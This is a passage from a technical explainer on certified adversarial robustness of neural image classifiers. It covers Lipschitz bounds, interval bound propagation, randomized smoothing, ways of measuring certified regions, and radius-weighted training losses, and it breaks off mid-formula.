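# Training objectives that enlarge the certified robustness region of a neural classifier

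## What is a certified robustness region, and how is one computed?

A certified robustness region is a set of inputs around a data point for which a classifier's prediction provably stays the same. A classifier maps an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, to one of a fixed number of classes. Researchers want such regions because neural classifiers with high test accuracy often change their prediction after a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the systematic study of these perturbations to independent work by Biggio and colleagues, who treated them as a security problem for support vector machines and neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues, who found them in deep image classifiers.

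The most common defence, adversarial training, trains the network on harmful perturbations found by an attack algorithm. It often helps, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten "eight" on which a standard attack failed after 200 steps and 10 random restarts, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network classify it as a "two". A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated region changes the network's answer. The size of the region that can be certified depends partly on the network, so a training method can try to enlarge it.

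### Logits, margins and distances

A neural classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. Certifying a network directly means proving that the margin stays positive throughout a region.

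The size of a region is measured using a norm, such as l2 or l-infinity. The l2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature, so an l-infinity radius of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation within an l2 radius of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1000 pixels by 8 levels each.

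The robust radius of a correctly classified input is the distance, in the chosen norm, to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. The radius of a misclassified input is zero by standard convention, as in *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020).

For a linear model one can work out the robust radius by hand. Take two features, two classes, and a margin of

m(x) = x₁ + 9x₂ + b,

with b chosen so that m = 1.8 at the input of interest. Suppose each feature may move by at most ε. The most damaging move lowers both features by ε, and the margin falls by ε + 9ε = 10ε. It reaches zero at ε = 1.8/10 = 0.18, which is the robust radius in the l-infinity norm. For the l2 norm, the most damaging step points directly against the weight vector (1, 9), whose length is √(1² + 9²) = √82, or about 9.06. A step of length r then costs √82·r, and the margin reaches zero at 1.8/√82, about 0.199.

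The two radii define different shapes. The l-infinity region is a square whose corners lie about 0.255 from the centre, outside the disc of radius 0.199, but the disc extends farther than the square along either axis. Neither region contains the other, so a radius means little unless its norm is stated.

### Why a lower bound has to do

The calculation above worked because a linear margin falls at the same rate everywhere, which is generally not true of a deep network's margin. Most networks in this literature use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit that can switch between these two behaviors doubles the number of cases an exhaustive proof may have to consider.

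Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm handles every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) contains a related proof that finding the worst perturbation inside a box is NP-hard for such networks. Even approximating the radius can be hard. For the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true radius, where n is the number of neurons. For the l2 norm, Zhai and colleagues knew of no such theorem in 2020 but thought hardness very likely. Chiron, Mamalet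 and colleagues (2026) treat it as a fact in *LiST*.

These are worst-case results, so some networks may be easier to verify. Weng and colleagues report that the exact solver Reluplex can take a few hours to verify one data point on a network with 300 hidden neurons. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image on a small network trained with a rival certified method, and at a perturbation size of 0.1 it ran out of time on only 3 of 10,000 test digits. The difficulty of verifying a network evidently depends on how it was trained.

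Certification methods therefore compute a certified radius, which is a lower bound on the robust radius and is again set to zero for misclassified inputs. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out that any successful attack gives an upper bound on the robust radius.

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that a confidently wrong prediction can have a valid certificate that it will remain wrong nearby. On a test set, we can account for this by setting the radius of misclassified inputs to zero, but we can't do this in deployment because the labels are unknown.

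### Lipschitz certificates

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, then the margin can lose at most K for each unit of distance travelled, and

certified radius = logit margin / K.

In the linear example, K is 10 for the l-infinity norm and √82 for the l2 norm, and the formula gives the exact radii, 0.18 and 0.199. For a differentiable network, K is the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient over all inputs. The dual of the l-infinity norm is the sum of absolute values, which gives 1 + 9 = 10 in the example, and the l2 norm is its own dual.

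Often a Lipschitz constant L is known for the whole logit vector but not for the margin. For any l_p norm, Brau and colleagues give a certified radius equal to the margin divided by L·2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The divisor is √2·L for l2 and 2L for l-infinity. The extra factor arises because the margin is a difference of two logits, and a perturbation can lower the true class's logit while raising a rival's. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), this guarantee is tight if the Lipschitz constant is the only thing known about the network.

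Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, as Chiron and colleagues note, so practitioners usually multiply the constants of the individual layers. For the l2 norm, a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and ReLU's is 1. The product is a valid upper bound but often much too large, because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. One refinement, in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), divides the difference between the true logit and each rival by that difference's own Lipschitz constant, then takes the smallest result. Another uses a local constant, valid only near the input. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) notes that local constants can give tighter certificates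 but make certification significantly slower.

A loss that rewards only large logit margins can fall steadily while the certified region stays the same size. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten also multiplies its margin and its Lipschitz constant by ten, so the certified radius does not change, as Chiron and colleagues show. In the linear example, weights of (2, 18) give a margin of 3.6 and a constant of 20, and the l-infinity radius is still 0.18.

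### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts from the region itself. One fixes a perturbation size ε, so that each input feature lies in an interval, and then computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every neuron, layer by layer. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps one plain interval per neuron. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a midpoint μ and a half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns these into

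μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. A ReLU acts on the two ends of the interval separately. At the output, the method certifies the region if

lower bound of the true logit > upper bound of every other logit.

The argument is sound because the intervals at each layer contain every value the layer can produce, and usually some it cannot. If the true class scores highest for every combination of values in these intervals, it also scores highest for the combinations that can occur. The procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Each run tests one value of ε, so finding a radius requires repeating the run with larger and smaller values to find the largest one that succeeds.

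Applying the rule to the margin of the linear model gives a half-width of (1 + 9)ε = 10ε, so the certificate holds up to ε = 0.18, the exact answer. Applying it to the two logits separately may give a smaller value. Suppose that the true logit has weights (3, 5) and the other logit has weights (2, −4), which subtract to (1, 9). The lower bound of the true logit falls by 8ε and the upper bound of the other rises by 6ε, so the gap of 1.8 closes at ε = 1.8/14, about 0.129. The value is smaller for the same classifier because the separate calculations allow each feature to take different values in each logit, although both logits depend on the same two features.

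Gowal and colleagues repair this at the output by subtracting the logits first and bounding the difference, which in the example restores 0.18. The same loss of information occurs in the hidden layers, where that step does not help. Weng and colleagues carry linear functions of the input through the network in place of bare intervals. When the input y of a ReLU can range from a negative l to a positive u, they enclose its output between two parallel lines:

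u·y/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u·(y − l)/(u − l).

Neurons that are always on or always off need no approximation. On small networks, the bounds came within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum from Reluplex, and the algorithms ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

The reasoning above assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which checks bound-propagation certificates inside a proof assistant, cites earlier work in which numerical error alone was enough to refute robustness claims. It also warns that converting a trained network into the format a verifier reads can change what the network computes, so that the proof applies to a slightly different network from the one in use.

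### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing leaves the network's internals alone. It builds a new classifier that returns the majority vote of a base classifier over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that the base classifier returns the most likely class on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change within an l2 distance of

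certified radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A),

provided that p_A exceeds one half. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, for example, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues consider all base classifiers that return the top class with probability p_A around the original input, and find the one for which this probability falls most when the input shifts by δ. They show that it is linear, with a decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of returning the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Every other base classifier with the same p_A returns the top class with at least this probability after the shift.

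Smoothing therefore leaves the certified l2 radius of a linear model unchanged. In the running example, with noise of σ = 0.25, the margin is normally distributed with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.25·√82, so p_A is about 0.787. The formula then gives a radius of 0.25 × 0.795, or about 0.199, the same as before.

For a neural network, p_A cannot be computed exactly, so certification estimates it from N noisy samples at confidence 1 − α. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses 100 samples to guess the top class and a fresh 100,000 to count how often that class appears. It converts the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A and uses that bound in the formula. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. With α = 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that it returns a radius within which the vote can change. In the linear example, an average draw of 100,000 samples would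 lower the certified radius from 0.199 to about 0.195.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p_A could still be slightly below 1. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) put the largest certifiable radius in this setting at about 3.8σ in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. Certification is slow as well. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. But the method works with a base classifier of any size or design. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, and the base network may still be as fragile as before.

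### Certified accuracy

A certified radius applies to a single input, so a classifier is described by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracies of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0 for their smoothed ImageNet classifiers, with the best noise level chosen separately for each radius. The noise that makes large radii possible also lowers ordinary accuracy, which was 67% for the classifier chosen at radius 0.5 and 44% for the one chosen at 3.0.

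The share of inputs on which the classifier is both correct and robust at a given radius lies between certified accuracy, the lower bound, and accuracy under attack, the upper bound (for a smoothed classifier, up to the small failure probability α). Many papers summarize the curve of certified accuracy against radius by the average certified radius, which counts misclassified inputs as zero. Volume is another possible measure of size for regions whose width differs across features.

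### Two ways to enlarge a certified region

A tighter proof can enlarge the certified region without changing the network, as in the move from 0.129 to 0.18 in the linear example. The same can happen with randomized smoothing. If the top class has probability 0.45 on noisy copies and the runner-up has 0.10, the formula above certifies nothing, because 0.45 is below one half. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version that uses both probabilities, (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A belongs to the top class and p_B to the runner-up. At σ = 1, this version gives a radius of about 0.58.

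This requires confidence bounds for several classes at once, and the simple correction divides α by the number of classes, which loosens each bound. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, recover some of the loss by merging unlikely classes into groups, so that α is divided among fewer bounds. A tighter proof does not reduce accuracy, because the classifier is unchanged, but the certified radius still cannot exceed the robust radius.

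Training can move the decision boundary away from the input. If a learning algorithm reduces the second weight of the linear model from 9 to 4 and keeps the margin at 1.8, the l-infinity radius doubles from 0.18 to 1.8/5 = 0.36. In a deep network, training can also shrink the gap between the certified and the robust radius by producing weights on which a crude proof works well. Gowal and colleagues measured this on networks trained with IBP. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, plain intervals left 8.21% of test images misclassified or unproved, against 8.05% for a solver that needs far more computation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96% at ε = 8/255, but they were further apart at ε = 2/255, at 55.88% and 49.98%. IBP bounds can be very loose on arbitrary networks, so most of this closeness comes from the training.

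IBP training can reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs. On ImageNet images downscaled to 64 by 64 pixels, the IBP-trained network of Gowal and colleagues misclassified 84.04% of unperturbed test images, compared with 48.84% for the same kind of network after standard training. Each misclassified image has a certified radius of zero, so a method that enlarges the regions around some inputs can remove the regions around others.

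## How can the size of a certified region be measured?

The linear classifier of the previous section has two certified regions around the same input, an l-infinity square of half-width 0.18 and an l2 disc of radius 0.199. Which is larger depends on the measure. Researchers compare regions by their radius in a fixed norm, their volume, the geometric mean of their half-widths, or whether one contains the other. These measures disagree even in two dimensions, and they can disagree drastically in the thousands of dimensions of an image.

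### Radius in a fixed norm

The radius of a region in a given norm is the radius of the largest ball in that norm that is centred on the input and fits inside the region. In two dimensions, a disc with an l2 radius of 0.199 has an l-infinity radius of only 0.199/√2, about 0.141, because an l-infinity ball is a square and the corners of any larger square would fall outside the disc. An axis-aligned square with an l-infinity radius of 0.18 also has an l2 radius of 0.18.

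This measure suits a threat model in which an attacker can change the input in any direction, up to a limit in the chosen norm. If the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.15, the square's certificate rules out a successful attack, but the disc's does not.

The radius of a norm-ball certificate can't exceed the distance from the input to the closest decision boundary, however far away the boundary is in other directions. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) therefore call all such certificates worst-case. They cite earlier evidence that only a few directions around a typical input lead to an adversarial example, so much of the safe space may lie outside the ball.

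A radius can also describe a region that isn't a ball. The inputs to which a ReLU network gives the same label form a union of polytopes (flat-sided regions), and the network is linear on each polytope. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) treats the exact robust radius as the radius of the largest ball centred on a given input that fits inside this union.

### Volume

Volume takes account of the room in every direction. For a box with half-widths ε₁ to εₙ,

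volume = 2ⁿ · ε₁ε₂⋯εₙ.

For an l2 ball of radius r,

volume = π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1) · rⁿ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions (Γ(k + 1) = k! for a whole number k). An ellipsoid with semi-axes a₁ to aₙ has the same constant in front, with the product a₁a₂⋯aₙ in place of rⁿ.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give one formula for the whole family. The region where the sum of |δᵢ/aᵢ|^p is at most 1 has volume

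(2Γ(1 + 1/p))ⁿ / Γ(1 + n/p) · a₁a₂⋯aₙ.

Setting p = 2 gives the ellipsoid, and letting p go to infinity gives the box. Setting p = 1 gives a stretched l1 ball, for which the constant is 2ⁿ/n!.

In the linear example, the square has an area of 4 × 0.18², or 0.130, and the disc has an area of π × 0.199², or 0.124. The square is larger by area, although the disc has the larger l2 radius.

Volume is most useful when the width of a region differs across features. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) certifies boxes with a separate half-width for each pixel and measures their size by the product of the half-widths. For the linear classifier, one such box has half-widths 0.9 and 0.1. The worst point in this box reduces the margin by 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, which brings it exactly to zero, as the worst point in the square does. The box has an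 area of 0.36, almost three times that of the square.

### What high dimension does to volume

Enlarging an n-dimensional region by a factor s in every direction multiplies its volume by sⁿ. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072. A 1% increase in radius, which is too small to notice on a plot, therefore multiplies the volume by 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 2 × 10¹³.

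The constant in the volume formula for the l2 ball also shrinks rapidly towards zero as the dimension grows, because the gamma function in its denominator grows factorially. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, put the volume of a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions at about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁵. A cube of equal volume has a half-width of 0.037. Its corners lie about 2.06 from the centre, outside the ball, but the ball reaches 27 times as far along each axis, so two regions of equal volume can protect against very different attacks.

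For this reason, researchers report the logarithm or n-th root of the volume. On CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues found a median certified volume of 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for ordinary randomized smoothing and 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ for their own method, a difference of 1,202 orders of magnitude. Balls with these volumes would have radii of about 0.51 and 1.24, which differ by a factor of about 2.5.

Comparing volumes across norms is even riskier. In the same experiment, a smoothing method that certifies l1 balls had a median volume of 10⁻⁹⁵⁷³. An l1 ball of that volume has a radius of about 0.43, not much less than 0.51. The two methods' volumes differ by 5,000 orders of magnitude mostly because an l1 ball has very little volume for its radius in high dimension.

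### The geometric mean of the half-widths

The geometric mean of the half-widths is the n-th root of their product. Its logarithm is the log-volume divided by n:

log (geometric mean) = (log ε₁ + ⋯ + log εₙ) / n.

The geometric mean of a box's half-widths ranks boxes with the same number of dimensions in the same order as volume does. Unlike volume, it is a length in the same units as the input features, and it equals the half-widths' common value when they are all equal. For an ellipsoid, the semi-axes replace the half-widths. Eiras and colleagues call this geometric mean the proxy radius, and Hong and colleagues use the same quantity under another name.

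Liu and colleagues used the geometric mean to compare their boxes with the best uniform ones, on images with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1. For a small network trained normally on handwritten digits, the uniform half-width averaged 0.0295 and the geometric mean of the non-uniform half-widths averaged 0.0349. In the 784 dimensions of a digit image, this ratio of 1.18 corresponds to a factor of about 10⁵⁷ in volume. For the same network after adversarial training, the figures were 0.0692 and 0.1678. The largest ratio, 5.2, came from an adversarially trained network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Adversarial training seems to leave many pixels with little influence on the prediction, so a box can extend further along those pixels.

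The geometric mean omits the constant factor in each shape's volume formula, so it can only compare regions of the same kind. In the linear example, it is 0.199 for the disc and 0.18 for the square, although the square has the larger area.

### What volume leaves out

The box with half-widths 0.9 and 0.1 has a larger area than the square because it is wider along the first feature, which has a weight of only 1 in the margin. Along the second feature, which has a weight of 9, the box is narrower. Its radius is therefore 0.1 in both norms, compared with 0.18 for the square. If an attacker changes the second feature by 0.15, the input leaves the box but stays inside the square. The prediction doesn't change there, but the box doesn't certify this.

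The more features there are, the less the other half-widths must widen to offset one that shrinks. If one of 3,072 half-widths shrinks to a thousandth of its value, widening each of the others by 0.23% restores the volume, but the radius of the box still falls by a factor of a thousand. An objective that rewards only volume therefore does little to keep any single half-width from shrinking.

The same thing can happen with randomized smoothing when the noise has a different standard deviation σᵢ for each feature. The certified region is then an ellipsoid, longer where the noise is stronger. Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, prove that its l2 radius is

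½ · min(σᵢ) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Stronger noise on the other features lengthens the ellipsoid but can only affect the radius by changing the class probabilities.

Hong and colleagues measured both the radius and the geometric mean. When they learned one noise pattern for a whole dataset, certified accuracy improved only modestly at a given radius but substantially at a given geometric mean. On CIFAR-10, a hand-designed pattern with weaker noise at the centre of the image lowered certified accuracy at a given radius but gave a better trade-off when measured by geometric mean. Hong and colleagues therefore treat the geometric mean as an auxiliary measure, not a guarantee.

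Extra certified volume may be useful even when the certified radii are no larger. Pfrommer and colleagues' classifier first projects each CIFAR-10 image onto 450 principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most, and discards the rest. Perturbations in the discarded directions cannot change the prediction, so the certified region is an infinitely long cylinder. They count only the part inside the cube of valid images. The certified l2 radii in the projected space are similar to those of ordinary smoothing, and accuracy is 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing, so the gain in volume comes from the discarded directions.

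In a test on an unprotected network, perturbations confined to the components of lowest variance succeeded about as often as a standard attack when they had roughly four times its l-infinity budget. The added volume therefore covers attacks that work, though not those that need the smallest budget.

The reported volumes are lower bounds. The bound does not always increase with the certified radius, so the method substitutes whichever smaller radius gives the largest bound. With 450 components out of 3,072, that radius is never more than 450/(2 × 3072), about 0.073. Typical certified radii are several times larger, so increasing them further would usually leave the reported volume unchanged.

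Volume fits best as a measure when disturbances are random rather than chosen by an attacker. If a disturbance is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed set around the input, the chance that it falls in a certified region inside that set is proportional to the region's volume. Even then, volume can greatly understate robustness in high dimensions. For example, if the noise is uniform over a cube in 3,072 dimensions, a certified cube with sides 1% shorter contains a random disturbance with a probability of only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, although the classifier may be right almost everywhere outside the certified cube.

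### The superset test

Eiras and colleagues propose comparing certified regions by containment rather than by a single number. When two classifiers make the same prediction at an input, one certificate is superior to the other only if its region strictly contains the other's. This ranking holds for every threat model, because any set of attacks that fits inside the smaller region also fits inside the larger one. The larger region also has at least as great a radius in every norm and at least as great a volume.

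Containment is easy to check for simple shapes with a common centre. A box contains another box if each of its half-widths is at least as large as the other's. An ellipsoid contains an l2 ball if its shortest semi-axis is at least as long as the ball's radius. ANCER, a method for finding large ellipsoids, includes this condition in its search.

For many pairs of regions, neither contains the other, so the test cannot rank them. For example, the square extends beyond the disc at its corners, while the disc extends beyond the square along the axes. The test also cannot rank the long box against either shape, because the box is the widest of the three along the first feature and the narrowest along the second.

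| Certified region | l-infinity radius | l2 radius | Area | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, half-width 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.130 | 0.18 |
| Disc, radius 0.199 | 0.141 | 0.199 | 0.124 | 0.199 |
| Box, half-widths 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.3 |

Each of the four columns ranks the regions differently, although the classifier and the input are the same. An engineer who knows which perturbations an attacker can make doesn't need these rankings and can check directly whether the certified region contains all of them.

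### Regions that are not a single ball

The three regions in the table belong to one classifier, which keeps its prediction in all of them, so their union is also a certified region. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) states more generally that every subset of a certified region is certified, and so is any union of regions certified for the same property. The union of the square and the disc contains both, so it is better than either by the superset test. Its l-infinity radius is still 0.18, because that is already the robust radius.

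Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, use unions of certified balls to enlarge the l2 radius given by randomized smoothing. For an input x₁, the method looks for a point x₂ at a small distance d₂ whose certified ball, of radius r₂, encloses the certified ball around x₁. Every input within r₂ − d₂ of x₁ then has the same label as x₁. A gradient search moves x₂ to maximize r₂ − d₂.

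The edge of the second ball comes closest to x₁ on the side facing away from x₂, so the method tries to cover that spot with a third ball. If the third ball has radius r₃ and its centre is d₃ from x₁, the combined radius r satisfies

r² = [d₂(r₃² − d₃²) + d₃(r₂² − d₂²)] / (d₂ + d₃).

For example, if both distances are 1 and both radii are 2, either ball alone guarantees a radius of 1 around x₁, but their union guarantees √3, or about 1.73. The nearest points outside the union lie on the ring where the two spheres meet. Increasing the radius further would require enough balls to cover the whole ring, and that number grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method uses at most three balls.

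The last step accounts for the limited range of pixel values. If the nearest edge of the second ball lies outside that range, no valid image can reach it, so the method measures the distance to the nearest edge that one can reach. This changes the threat model slightly, because the resulting radius applies only to attackers who must submit valid images.

Cullen and colleagues report larger certificates for more than 80% of inputs from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The average increase was about 5% at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, the share of inputs certified at a given radius rose by about four percentage points. Cullen and colleagues attribute the gains to information from neighbouring points that a certificate computed at x₁ alone does not use.

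This explanation cannot be right for the step with one enclosing ball, at least when the class probabilities are exact. Cohen and colleagues' theorem implies that moving a distance d₂ from x₂ to x₁ lowers σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most d₂. Hence r₁ ≥ r₂ − d₂, so the original certificate was already at least as large as the new one. The same argument works for the two-probability formula that Cullen and colleagues use.

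Sampling error could produce an apparent gain, because the probabilities were estimated from 1,000 to 1,500 noisy copies. In the linear example with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, an average draw of 1,000 copies certifies a radius of about 0.164, while the exact value is 0.199. Estimating the radius at many points and keeping the best result can recover part of this difference, but it also favours estimates that are too high by chance. Keeping the stated confidence would require dividing α among all the points tried or estimating the chosen balls again from fresh samples. The third ball and the limited pixel range may still give real gains. For a linear classifier, the pixel-range step can do so whenever the nearest point on the decision boundary is not a valid image.

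The search is slow because every new position of a ball requires a new set of noisy copies. On Tiny-ImageNet, the standard certificate took 0.12 seconds per input. Adding the second ball raised this to 1.13 seconds with the faster of two gradient estimation methods, and using all three balls with the slower method took 7.95 seconds. Combining certificates at a single point is much faster. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies several certification formulas to the same input, which adds almost no computation because they all use the same estimated probabilities.

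## Which function of the radius should a training loss reward?

A training method that enlarges certified regions needs a loss that falls as the regions grow. When the regions are balls, their size is a single number, the certified radius r, and a common template for the loss is

loss = classification loss + λ · average of g(r).

The classification loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The function g is decreasing, so a larger radius lowers the second term. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

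The slope of g determines which inputs influence training most. If a small change to the network raises one input's radius by Δr, that input's contribution to the second term falls by about |g′(r)|·Δr, so |g′(r)| is the input's weight. Changing λ multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the choice of g matters because it affects the ratios between them.

### Four candidate functions

| g(r) | Weight at r = 0.1 | Weight at r = 0.5 | Weight at r = 2 |
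|---|---|---|---|
| −r | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(γ − r, 0), with γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| exp(−αr), with α = 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| −log r | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |

The linear function −r gives every input the same weight, so minimizing it maximizes the average radius. Suppose a training step reduces one radius from 0.1 to 0.05 and increases another from 2 to 2.1. The average rises, so −r rewards the step, even though the more vulnerable input has lost half its radius. The other three functions penalize the step.

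The hinge function max(γ − r, 0) has the same slope as −r until the radius r reaches the threshold γ. An input whose radius exceeds γ adds nothing to the gradient of this term. A hinge suits a designer who cares about one particular radius. MACER, a training method for randomized smoothing, uses a hinge.

The exponential and the negative logarithm both give more weight to inputs with smaller radii, over the whole range. With the exponential, the ratio between two weights depends on α and the difference between the radii. An input at 0.1 has about 7 times the weight of an input at 2 if α is 1, and about 13,000 times if α is 5. With −log r, the ratio depends only on the quotient of the radii, so it is 20 for these two inputs.

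The gradient of −log r does not depend on the units of the input. If an engineer stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every radius grows by a factor of 255, which changes −log r only by a constant. The hinge and the exponential, however, need new values of γ and α.

Minimizing the average of −log r maximizes the geometric mean of the radii across inputs. (In the previous section, the geometric mean ran across the features of a single box.) For a Lipschitz certificate, where r is the margin m divided by the Lipschitz constant K, the function also splits into two parts:

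−log r = log K − log m.

Doubling the margin therefore lowers the loss by log 2, and so does halving the Lipschitz constant. In the linear example, reducing the second weight from 9 to 4 halves K from 10 to 5, which lowers the loss by log 2.

### Inputs with a radius of zero

A misclassified input has a certified radius of zero, where the logarithm is undefined. A correctly classified input very close to the decision boundary can also cause trouble. At a radius of 0.001, its weight is 1,000, which equals the combined weight of a hundred inputs at a radius of 0.1.

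One remedy is masking, which applies g only to correctly classified inputs and leaves the others to the classification loss. For −log r, masking makes the loss jump at the decision boundary. When an input crosses to the correct side, its penalty goes from zero to an arbitrarily large value, so correcting a mistake can raise the total loss. The gradient doesn't include this jump, but a large training step can carry the input back across the boundary and lower the loss.

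Another remedy is to add a small positive constant c to the radius, which makes the loss −log(r + c). The weight becomes 1/(r + c), which never exceeds 1/c. With c = 0.1, the weights at the three radii in the table are 5, 1.7 and 0.48. The loss is now finite for a misclassified input, but its gradient is zero because the certified radius stays at zero under any small change to the network. The classification loss still has to get the input onto the correct side of the decision boundary.

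None of the training methods described below applies −log to the radius. The evidence on functions that favour small radii comes from the exponential.

### Conflicts between data points

The main argument for favouring small radii comes from Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. They measured how the decision boundary moves during adversarial training, which uses the same perturbation limit for every input. For each correctly classified input, they defined the speed of the boundary as the rate at which its distance from the input changes. A positive speed means the input is becoming more robust.

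To compute the speed, they first use an attack to find the boundary point x̂ closest to the input. If φ is the logit margin, θ the network's weights and θ′ the direction in which training is changing them, then

speed = (∇θ φ(x̂) · θ′) / ‖∇ₓ φ(x̂)‖.

The numerator is the rate at which the margin at x̂ rises. Dividing by the denominator, which is measured in the dual norm, converts this rate into a distance. A given rise moves the boundary less where the margin is steeper.

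Xu and colleagues took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one from ordinary training and one from adversarial training, and ran one iteration of adversarial training on a batch of images. They then looked at the images that were closer to the boundary than the perturbation limit of 8/255. The training step is meant to protect these vulnerable images, but the boundary moved towards 28.8% of them in the first network and 29.4% in the second, making them more vulnerable. Each figure comes from a single batch, and the distances are upper bounds found by an attack.

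Let wᵢ be the weight of input i and sᵢ its speed. A training step lowers the average of g when

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ⋯ + wₘsₘ > 0.

If g is decreasing, all the weights are positive, so a step that moves the boundary away from every input lowers the loss. But the loss can also fall when some speeds are negative, meaning that the boundary moves closer to those inputs. If g is also strictly convex, its slope flattens as the radius grows, so the inputs closest to the boundary have the largest weights, and a negative speed at one of them is harder to offset.

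For two inputs at distances 0.1 and 2, the linear function allows the first distance to shrink whenever the second grows by more than the first shrinks. With −log r, the second has to grow by more than 20 times as much. Convexity makes training less likely to sacrifice a vulnerable input, but does not rule it out.

Xu and colleagues use exp(−αr)/α, which weights each input by exp(−αr), and set the function to zero beyond a cutoff r₀ so that distant inputs have no influence. They report less conflict between inputs, and better robustness than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They consider the best choice of function an open problem. Their method uses estimated distances, so their results do not show which function works best on a certified radius.

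### Building a differentiable radius

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues applied the same idea to a certified radius in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. Their method, certified radius maximization (CRM), replaces the attack with a Lipschitz certificate, which gives a closed-form lower bound on the distance.

The logit margin contains a maximum over the rival classes, so its gradient involves only the true class and the strongest rival, and it jumps when another rival takes over. A smooth substitute, the soft margin, uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials (log-sum-exp):

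m_t = z_y − (1/t) · log Σ exp(t·z_j),

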